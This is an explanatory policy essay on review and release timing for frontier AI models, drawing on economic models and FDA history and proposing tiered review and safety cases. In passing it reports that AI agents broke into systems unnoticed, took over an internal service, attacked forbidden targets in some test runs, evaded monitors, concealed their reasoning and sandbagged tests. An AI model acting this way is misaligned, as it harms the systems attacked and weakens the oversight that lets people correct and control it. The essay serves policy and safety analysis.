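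In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans disputes the third assumption, arguing that people learn about many harms only when they use the technology. Slower adoption would then slow learning, and adopting sooner can be better because problems appear while regulators can still respond. His argument is stronger when adoption is reversible.

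In 2026, OpenAI's internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed, which supports Gans's view that people learn about harm through use. But this learning took place before public release, and some agents broke into systems for weeks without OpenAI noticing. Use reveals harm only if someone is watching for it. A limited release with good monitoring could therefore provide much of the learning that Gans wants at less risk than a public release.

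In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, industries can also adopt at different times, with the riskiest waiting longest. For a frontier AI system, this favours allowing its use in mathematics before unrestricted security work, provided the developer's filters can keep the two apart.

Charles Jones considers a much larger danger, human extinction, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to run AI before stopping for good. As people grow richer, another year of growth adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk (10% ÷ 1%).

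Jones starts with a year of life worth about six years' consumption. The answer then depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value:

| How income affects well-being | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount | 40 | About 55-fold | About 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | About 4.5 | About 1.6-fold | About 4% |

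Both rows assume the same growth and the same danger, so the change from four decades of AI to less than five years comes from a small difference in how much we value becoming very rich. People who agree on every fact about a model could therefore still disagree about its release.

Jones finds that medical progress changes the result. More consumption is a poor reason for rich people to risk their lives, but living longer is a much better one. If AI greatly reduces deaths from disease, even people in the second row may accept a considerable chance of extinction. The medical case for speed is therefore stronger than the purely economic one, provided the cures are real and depend on the more dangerous models.

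A government can't use his simplest model to decide whether to spend a month on review, because the model fixes the yearly danger at 1% whatever people do. In the model, waiting only postpones both the growth and the danger. A month of delay would improve the outcome only if developers or officials used it to bring the danger below 1%.

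## What does the record of faster drug approval show?

Governments have spent decades deciding how long to hold back risky but useful medicines, so there is far more evidence about drug approval than about the review of AI models. Kevin Hassett compared the two in May and wanted AI models to be "proven safe" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) record is a warning. His main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that Europeans could get years before Americans. He cites estimates that these delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for harmful drugs but not for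 the deaths of people waiting for good ones.

In July the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The FDA's history is still useful because researchers have studied what happened when the agency, at different times, shortened its reviews, worked to deadlines and accepted less proof.

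### The FDA's routes

Before applying for approval, a company normally tests a new drug in animals, then checks its toxicity in a few people, then its safety and effectiveness in larger groups of patients. The FDA examines the results and uses one of several processes to decide whether to approve the drug.

| Route | How long the FDA aims to take | Proof needed first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
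| Standard review | 10 months, after a 60-day check that the application is complete | Trials showing that the drug is safe and works | Monitoring, sometimes more trials |
| Priority review | 6 months, after the same check | The same | The same |
| Accelerated approval | Either of the above | An effect on an early indicator that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit | The company must run a trial to confirm the benefit |
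| Emergency authorisation | No fixed time | Reason to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Lasts only as long as the emergency, and the FDA can revoke it sooner |

Priority review shortens the wait without lowering the standard of proof, while accelerated approval lowers the standard, at least at first. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of new products had at least one special designation or came through an expedited route. Politicians keep adding to these options. Notice & Comment's *Beyond Psychedelics* describes an April 2026 order in which President Trump told the FDA to give "national priority vouchers" to suitable psychedelic drugs. The vouchers are meant to cut a review to a month or two.

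The Covid-19 pandemic showed that regulators can review a drug quickly and still require strong evidence. In March 2020 the FDA gave emergency authorisation to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on thin evidence, then revoked it 79 days later after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work against Covid-19. In December it authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 21 days after the companies applied, but they already had results from a trial of about 44,000 people. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that speeding up vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health.

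Chilson contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically lasts. But the FDA's own review takes only about one of those years. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main burden of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments companies must run before the agency decides. A 30-day review of a model its developer has already tested resembles only the last step of drug approval. It would become as burdensome as Chilson fears only if officials also demanded something like clinical trials.

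### What did the 1962 rules cost?

The best-known evidence against strict drug approval concerns the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which changed several things at once. Before then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had up to 180 days to object. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, put clinical trials under FDA supervision and removed the time limit, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

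Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new chemical entities (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before) that reached the American market. They averaged 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened under the old law by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies introduce more drugs when recent prescriptions and spending on doctors lead them to expect a bigger market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire drop in new drugs to the law.

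The drop in new drugs would have been welcome if the missing drugs were mostly useless. Peltzman looked for evidence of this in hospital purchases, the drugs state medical programmes paid for, and the American Medical Association's ratings. The ratings supported the law most. Of the rated drugs, 16 of 80 from 1960–62 seemed ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. But sales of the poor drugs had tended to fall within a few years anyway. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

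His estimate depends heavily on 15 years of data. Introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In his model, market conditions caused that fall, and the number would have recovered without the law. If no recovery was coming, the law would have reduced the number from about 27 to 16, a much smaller effect than he estimated. But Peltzman also found that America introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and about half as many in 1966–71, which suggests that something specifically American was responsible for the decline.

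Even if Peltzman was right about the law's total cost, he could not say how much came from the higher standard of proof, the removal of the deadline or the new rules on trials. His result is therefore weak evidence against a review that has a 30-day deadline and doesn't require proof that the product works. The paper also leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, even though the public had supported the law out of fear of unsafe drugs.

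The fear came from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. The wait was useful because Europeans were already taking the drug and doctors there noticed the harm. A government that holds back the world's most advanced AI model has no earlier users abroad to learn from.

Some Americans took thalidomide anyway, because its distributor had given it to doctors for experimental use, which the government barely regulated. The 1962 law therefore covered testing as well as sale. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 also happened during development or testing.

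Mulligan argues that an estimate of the costs the FDA imposes should also include what people do while they wait for a drug to be approved, since many turn to unsafe or ineffective treatments that the agency doesn't control. The equivalent for AI would be a customer who downloads an open-weight model while another model is under review.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the agency could decide faster without doing less work on each drug.

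Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, suspected that the deadlines had caused some harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

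The FDA strongly disputed the findings and said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times were a small and perhaps unusual comparison group. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, told CTV News that the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it.

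Using new data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They also found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in that data set. After they corrected the errors and adjusted for other differences between the drugs, the link between these approvals and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

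Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they later received a black-box warning. This is reassuring about the faster system as a whole, but it doesn't rule out Carpenter's claim, since drugs approved just before the deadline could be worse than average while the others were better.

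Both sides agree that deadlines make decisions bunch together. It is much less certain that the bunched decisions are worse, and the evidence is probably too weak to justify opposing deadlines in general.

A 30-day limit on reviewing AI models may cause more trouble than the FDA's deadlines, though. A reviewer with ten months can repeat a test that failed because of a setup error, but a reviewer on day 28 may have to give up on it. The FDA can also refuse approval when time runs out, and by 2008 it had relaxed its own rules about meeting the dates. Because the American AI review is voluntary, an official with an unanswered question on day 30 has to persuade the company to wait. Formally, this gives the government less power than the drug law before 1962, which gave the FDA 180 days to reject a drug.

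### Approval first, proof later

Accelerated approval is the closest thing in medicine to releasing an AI model on condition that the developer does more testing afterwards. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. All had more than five years of follow-up.

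| What had happened to the 46 uses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA had converted them to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| They had lost their approval | 10 | 22% |
| They were still waiting for a final outcome | 7 | 15% |
| A confirmatory trial had shown longer life or better quality of life (overlaps with the rows above) | 20 | 43% |

At least nine uses won regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In these cases the FDA often accepted another indirect measure, such as how long the cancer took to start growing again. Some of these drugs may still help patients in ways the trials didn't detect. Supporters of accelerated approval can also point out that patients got 20 valuable treatments sooner, which matters a great deal to someone who would have died before the second trial finished.

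Patients also took drugs that didn't help them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives two examples. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumour growth modestly, then revoked the approval in 2011 after a further trial found it did not extend women's lives. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and stayed on the market until 2023, although its confirmatory trial found no meaningful benefit.

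Companies are often slow to produce the promised evidence. When the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, it allowed nine years for the confirmatory trial, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. Companies are also often slow to finish the wider group of studies that they agree to do after any kind of approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that companies had completed 54% of the studies the FDA required in 2009 and 2010, and had not started 20%, after five to six years. FDA officials disputed this account.

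A company has less reason to finish a confirmatory trial quickly once its drug is on sale, especially if the results could take the drug off the market. In response, Congress let the FDA require in 2022 that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

The same problem would arise with an AI company that promised to finish its safeguard tests after launch. Such tests have the advantage of taking days or weeks instead of years. But if a developer replaces a model after only 10 to 15 months, it could miss a one-year deadline and lose almost nothing. Conditional release therefore needs much shorter deadlines than the FDA sets, and a consequence for missing them that applies while the model is still on sale.

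### How much proof is enough?

Statisticians can set the standard of proof by comparing the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work with the harm of rejecting one that does. The FDA normally accepts about a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. Lowering that chance makes a good drug more likely to fail, unless the company runs a larger trial.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept for 25 of the deadliest diseases in America. They weighed what patients lose when regulators reject a good drug, estimated from the burden of each disease, against the side effects of a useless one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%.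 For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lenient.

The method can support either faster or slower approval of AI. Much like the break-even calculation for a month's delay, it favours requiring less proof when the benefits are urgent and more when the possible damage is severe. Both conditions could apply to a model like GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has figures for its benefits and harms as good as those for pancreatic cancer.

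The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk, which makes the case for leniency weaker for AI than for drugs. A dying patient who chooses to try an unproven drug mostly risks their own health, and stands to benefit if it works. When a company releases an unproven model, a mathematician may benefit while a hospital that never used the model and had no say in its release is attacked with it.

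### Where a model differs from a drug

Suppose a company applies to sell a pill for high blood pressure. The application specifies the condition, the dose and the patients. Trials measure whether blood pressure falls, and reviewers know from experience to look for liver damage. If the pill turns out to be dangerous, it mostly harms the people who take it.

People use Astra for so many things that an application for it could not name one purpose, the way a drug application names a condition, and no single trial result would show that it works. Reviewers also could not list everything that might go wrong or estimate how likely each problem was. Carpenter and Ezell call this deep ambiguity and give it as one reason drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly.

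They add that regulators need to know what product they have approved. The chemical in a pill stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, as OpenAI did when it built always-on agents on Astra within a month of release. A drug that never reaches the market also usually does no harm, while someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause damage during testing.

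The Center for Data Innovation calls the comparison with the FDA "fundamentally misplaced". AI systems differ from drugs in ways that rule out copying the FDA's trials, but not all of those differences favour faster approval. AI systems can harm people who don't use them, and it is harder to know what could go wrong. Both are reasons for more caution than with drugs.

The strongest reason for less caution is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, whereas a drug company must recover pills from pharmacies and homes. Officials therefore need less proof before approving a hosted model, provided someone monitors it for problems. An open-weight model is harder to recall than any drug, because people can copy it indefinitely and it never expires.

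Some of the FDA's methods may still be useful for AI, even though drugs and AI systems differ. The AI Now Institute (2024) considers the agency a powerful lesson in how to design regulation that produces information as well as safe products. The FDA also weighs benefits against harms, which requires evidence of the benefits, and the institute notes that there is no agreement on what would count as effectiveness in AI. This would complicate OpenAI's argument that Astra deserved quick approval because of its discoveries. A drug reviewer would want to know what patients gain from the new drug itself, and the equivalent for Astra is what outside scientists can do with it that they couldn't do with GPT-5.6.

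Carpenter and Ezell also observe that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well because they will soon need approval for their next product. AI companies release new models every few months, so they would have even more reason to keep the regulator's trust.

Drug companies run most of their own trials, but the FDA can see the plans in advance, order changes and inspect the results. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer with less supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the plane's safety approval to Boeing's own employees. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing made the software more powerful late in development. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a congressional report, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more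 than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test result.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, probably far longer than it would have needed to examine the software properly the first time. Regulators had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so the practice isn't always reckless. But an official who reads only a developer's summary would not know about a test the developer left out.

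## How can review be matched to the level of danger?

The FDA has several routes for drugs, but the American AI framework only divides models into covered and not covered, and every covered model faces the same 30-day maximum. Officials could instead sort models into tiers and reserve the most demanding review for the most dangerous ones. They would need to choose a trigger, meaning a fact about a model or its developer that determines the tier, and decide what changes from one tier to the next.

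| Trigger | When officials can know it | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training | Very large training runs | Strong models that needed less computing | Stay just under the line |
| Size of the developer | At any time | Companies that can afford frontier models | Small companies with dangerous models | Train through a separate company |
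| Measured ability | Mostly after training | Dangerous skills that somebody tests for | Weak safeguards, and skills nobody tests for | Test briefly, or let the model underperform |
| Incidents | After something goes wrong | Carelessness, and models that overstep | Anything nobody noticed | Avoid looking |
| Skill at predicting text | After the first stage of training | General ability from that stage | Gains from later training | Make the score look worse |

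### Computing power and company size

Legislators like computing power as a trigger for review because officials can count it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill that would cover any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that did a thousand trillion useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so a developer needs many thousands of chips, which inspectors can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits computing power and tracks chips to check compliance, because neither country would trust the other's word.

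On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed a serious problem with this trigger. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶.

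A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would exempt some leading models. Since June, Anthropic has suggested 10²⁵ for large developers. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

A lower computing threshold would also go out of date. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. Two years after a legislature sets its threshold, a model built with just under that much computing would be as capable as one that needed eight times as much when the law passed.

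De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that computing power should be used to screen models, not to define their risk. A low threshold then does little harm, because it only determines which developers have to run tests, and a developer whose harmless model crosses it loses a few days. But the amount of computing power doesn't show whether a model is good at chemistry or at hacking.

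Rules based on training compute usually add a condition on company size. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares universities and start-ups the paperwork. It would also spare a small company that trained a strong open-weight model further for hacking, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

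### Measured ability

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring its danger. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

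The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, used AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. These had formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but hacking was only on a list of abilities to investigate. A regulator that adopted each company's levels could therefore put two models with equal hacking ability in different tiers, and each company could change its own thresholds.

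The National Security Agency's classified benchmark avoids both problems, since one agency applies it to every developer and developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. But developers also can't predict the result. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export control, where the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could announce that a model enters the top tier if it can take over a well-defended network unaided, without revealing which network they use in the test.

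Since a half-hearted test understates ability, a low score should count only if testers gave the model good tools and a large budget.

### Incidents

An incident can reveal what a test missed, such as a model's tendency to go beyond what it is permitted to do. S. 2938 lists many "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to labour markets. These may be sensible things to study, but many would make poor triggers for review because, for example, nobody could say which model had damaged a labour market. A better trigger would be unauthorised action against a real system, or a security failure that made such action possible.

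A developer could avoid an incident trigger by not searching its logs. Officials could respond by putting a developer that hasn't searched in the same tier as one that searched and found something serious. Searching would then never leave a developer in a higher tier than not searching. An outside auditor would still have to check that the search was real.

### Limits based on predicting text

In November OpenAI proposed a very different measure. The first stage of building a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers score this with the average loss,

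$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could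 loosen as safety methods improved.

Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power because it also captures gains in efficiency. That would help with models like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also warns that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on each developer's data and how it divides text into tokens.

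Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

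| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers from going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

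Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much capability growth would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). Epoch AI finds that the best score among all models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ivanov isn't sure his result applies to closed models, but if it does, scores would still rise by about 7 points a year under a strict limit.

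Kaplan observes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, could therefore work as another screen. A very good score would be a reason to examine a model closely, but a mediocre one wouldn't justify skipping the tests. Perplexity would be a poor way to decide between faster and slower release, because it doesn't separate scientific ability from hacking ability.

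Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, and he wants outside auditors inside AI companies. His view on monitoring is close to Altman and Brockman's. OpenAI's tests found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits but also better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. A tier based on ability to evade monitoring might therefore have put Astra under stricter review than Sol, despite its better behavior.

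### What can a tier change?

Once officials have placed a model in a tier, they can adjust how long the review lasts, what proof they require and how widely the model can be released. They can also adjust what happens if the review runs out of time, what the developer must do after release, and when they can recall the model.

De Mooy wants a model to go on sale by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This gives officials a reason to finish on time and lets companies plan around the deadline. But a developer could gain by answering questions slowly, so the review period should pause while officials wait for anything they have requested. For a very capable model, the default could be a more limited release, such as access for vetted users only.

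She also wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited access, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Limiting the outcomes to these five makes it harder for officials to leave a company waiting without a decision.

After release, developers could be required to report incidents, search logs repeatedly and give notice before connecting a model to powerful new tools. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on 29 September that includes voluntary independent audits. Officials could expect such audits of every model in the upper tiers.

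Governments also need rules for recalling models, because hospitals and banks now build services on them. De Mooy notes that Anthropic's customers learned in June that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without published criteria or a defined process for restoring access. Officials could begin by withdrawing only the function that caused the problem, so that a mathematician doesn't lose access to a model because someone found a way to make it write exploits.

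A tier of review could also apply before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, according to Faisal. OpenAI already requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Both measures delay the developer's own use of a model, which a review before public release doesn't do.

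### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to set out what could go wrong, explain why its precautions are sufficient and provide the evidence. A safety case must cover a particular use in particular conditions, because a general claim such as "Astra is safe" is too vague to test. A reviewer can examine each part of a more specific claim, such as "Offering Astra to the public through ChatGPT, with these filters, will not noticeably increase serious intrusions."

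A developer might support that claim with four others:

| Claim | Evidence in Astra's favour | What a reviewer could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can't get much help with attacks | Refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests | Someone who keeps trying may succeed |
| The model won't attack systems on its own initiative | Never went after forbidden targets in OpenAI's test | Did so in 60 of 499 runs of one AISI test |
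| Monitors will stop it if it does | They cover all public use with tools | It can sometimes evade them when told to |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Encryption and stricter isolation | OpenAI's isolation had failed that summer |

Laying out the case this way shows where it is weak. The second and third claims support each other because monitors matter most when a model oversteps. But if one kind of deception could defeat both, together they provide less assurance than they seem to. Reviewers would do better to spend their time investigating that possibility than repeating the jailbreak tests.

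Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company that wants to launch soon has a similar reason to start by assuming its system is safe. Officials should pay someone to look for flaws in the company's safety case.

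The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials can't tell whether six models are safe, and one of them is dangerous. If officials have to prove danger, all six go on sale and one does serious harm. If developers have to prove safety, all six wait, including the five harmless ones. Assuming the wait prevents the harm, the second rule is better when that harm would be more than five times as bad as delaying one harmless model. This is probably true in the highest tiers and false in the lowest, so the burden should move from officials to developers as the tiers rise.

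### Four tiers and four models

The following scheme is invented, but its parts come from the discussion above.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability with safeguards off | Little practical help to an attacker | Good at single steps, fails at long attacks | Takes over weakly defended networks unaided | Breaks into well-defended systems unaided |
| Longest review | 5 days | 10 days | 30 days | 30 days from a complete safety case |
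| Proof | Developer's test results | Officials repeat some tests | Safety case for the public version, which officials try to break | The same, plus evidence on containment and internal use |
| If time runs out | Release | Release | Vetted users only | No access beyond existing testers |
| First users | Everyone | Everyone | Vetted users, then everyone | Vetted users, then everyone with full safeguards |
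| After release | Incident reports | Also notice of major changes | Also log searches and audits | Also a tested emergency shutdown |
| Grounds for recall | Serious harm | Serious harm | Also a jailbreak that unlocks restricted abilities | Also a failure of containment |

Officials set a model's tier by what it can do without safeguards, and safeguards count only as part of the proof that it is safe. A developer with a serious, unexplained incident moves up one tier until it has explained the incident and fixed the cause. An open-weight model gets no credit for safeguards that users can remove.

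A model that proves difficult theorems but cannot break into even weakly defended test networks, when testers give it plenty of time and good tools, belongs in tier 1 or 2, so it would be on sale within 10 days. Today officials could take 30 days if they considered the model covered, so the tiers would shorten the wait by up to 25 days.

A model that is good at science but poor at hacking may be rare, since the two abilities tend to grow together. A system that only writes formal proofs is more likely to fit that description than a general-purpose model as good at mathematics as Astra. People could also reasonably dispute a low hacking score if the testers had stopped early.

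GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest of the four to place. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had already taken over AISI's weakly defended network, which suggests tier 3. Sol would then have had a review of up to 30 days, close to the 27 or more days that officials were involved. But on 5 July, three days before clearance, OpenAI found agents in control of one of its internal services. If that counted as a serious unexplained incident, Sol would have moved to tier 4, and OpenAI would have needed to show that its containment worked. OpenAI was still strengthening that containment in August, so the launch could have been delayed by more than a month.

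A delay that long could have held up Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the forced Euler problem, which used Sol. OpenAI could also have argued that staff had repaired the service within two days and that the fault was unrelated to the filtered public product. Given what people knew at the time, tier 3 with a hard question about the incident seems more defensible than tier 4.

GPT-6 Astra goes in tier 4 if officials accept OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI settled that rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. If the safety case had been complete on 1 September, officials could have taken until 1 October to review it, so the public might have waited up to 28 days longer. The wait would have been shorter if officials had reviewed a draft in August.

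OpenAI's evidence for the rating had gaps, so tier 3 was arguable in September. AISI's results in December make it much harder to defend.

An open-weight model with Astra's abilities would also be in tier 4, but its developer could hardly complete the safety case. The developer couldn't rely on filters, monitors or a shutdown. It would have to show either that training had removed the model's hacking ability and that others couldn't cheaply restore it, or that attackers already had something equally capable. The current framework excludes open-weight models, so this one would go from no review to an indefinite wait. S. 2938 would count publishing such a model as deployment.

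The placement of open-weight models is the most contested. Open weights let people use a model without depending on a few companies. Axios reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended broad access in July as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing the same week but did not go as far as supporting a ban on open models. If a Chinese company published an equivalent model first, holding back an American one would prevent little harm. Until then, there is good reason for the developer to carry the burden of proof, because nobody can undo the release.

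| Model | Wait in 2026 | Longest wait in the scheme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in science, weak at hacking | Up to 30 days, if covered | 5 or 10 days | Probably faster |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 27 days of official involvement | 30 days, or over a month longer in tier 4 | Similar or slower |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed; launched 3 September | Until 1 October | Probably slower |
| Open-weight model like Astra | None | No fixed end | Much slower |

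### Thresholds that go out of date

If the best model's score rises 14 points a year, new models would reach a threshold set seven points above today's best score in about six months. Every new frontier model would soon fall into the top tier, so the tiers would no longer distinguish among them.

A threshold can also become too strict as the ability spreads. OpenAI cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. Once attackers can download a model as good as Astra, making the public wait for a hosted one mostly delays honest users. Officials could then drop the wait for hosted models at that level but keep the monitoring, reporting and shutdown duties, because the ability can still do harm.

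Governments sometimes have to lower the threshold for review because attacks have become cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded no more often than GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network, but its median run cost about 60% less. Under a threshold based only on success rates, the two models would count as equally dangerous, even though an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer one.

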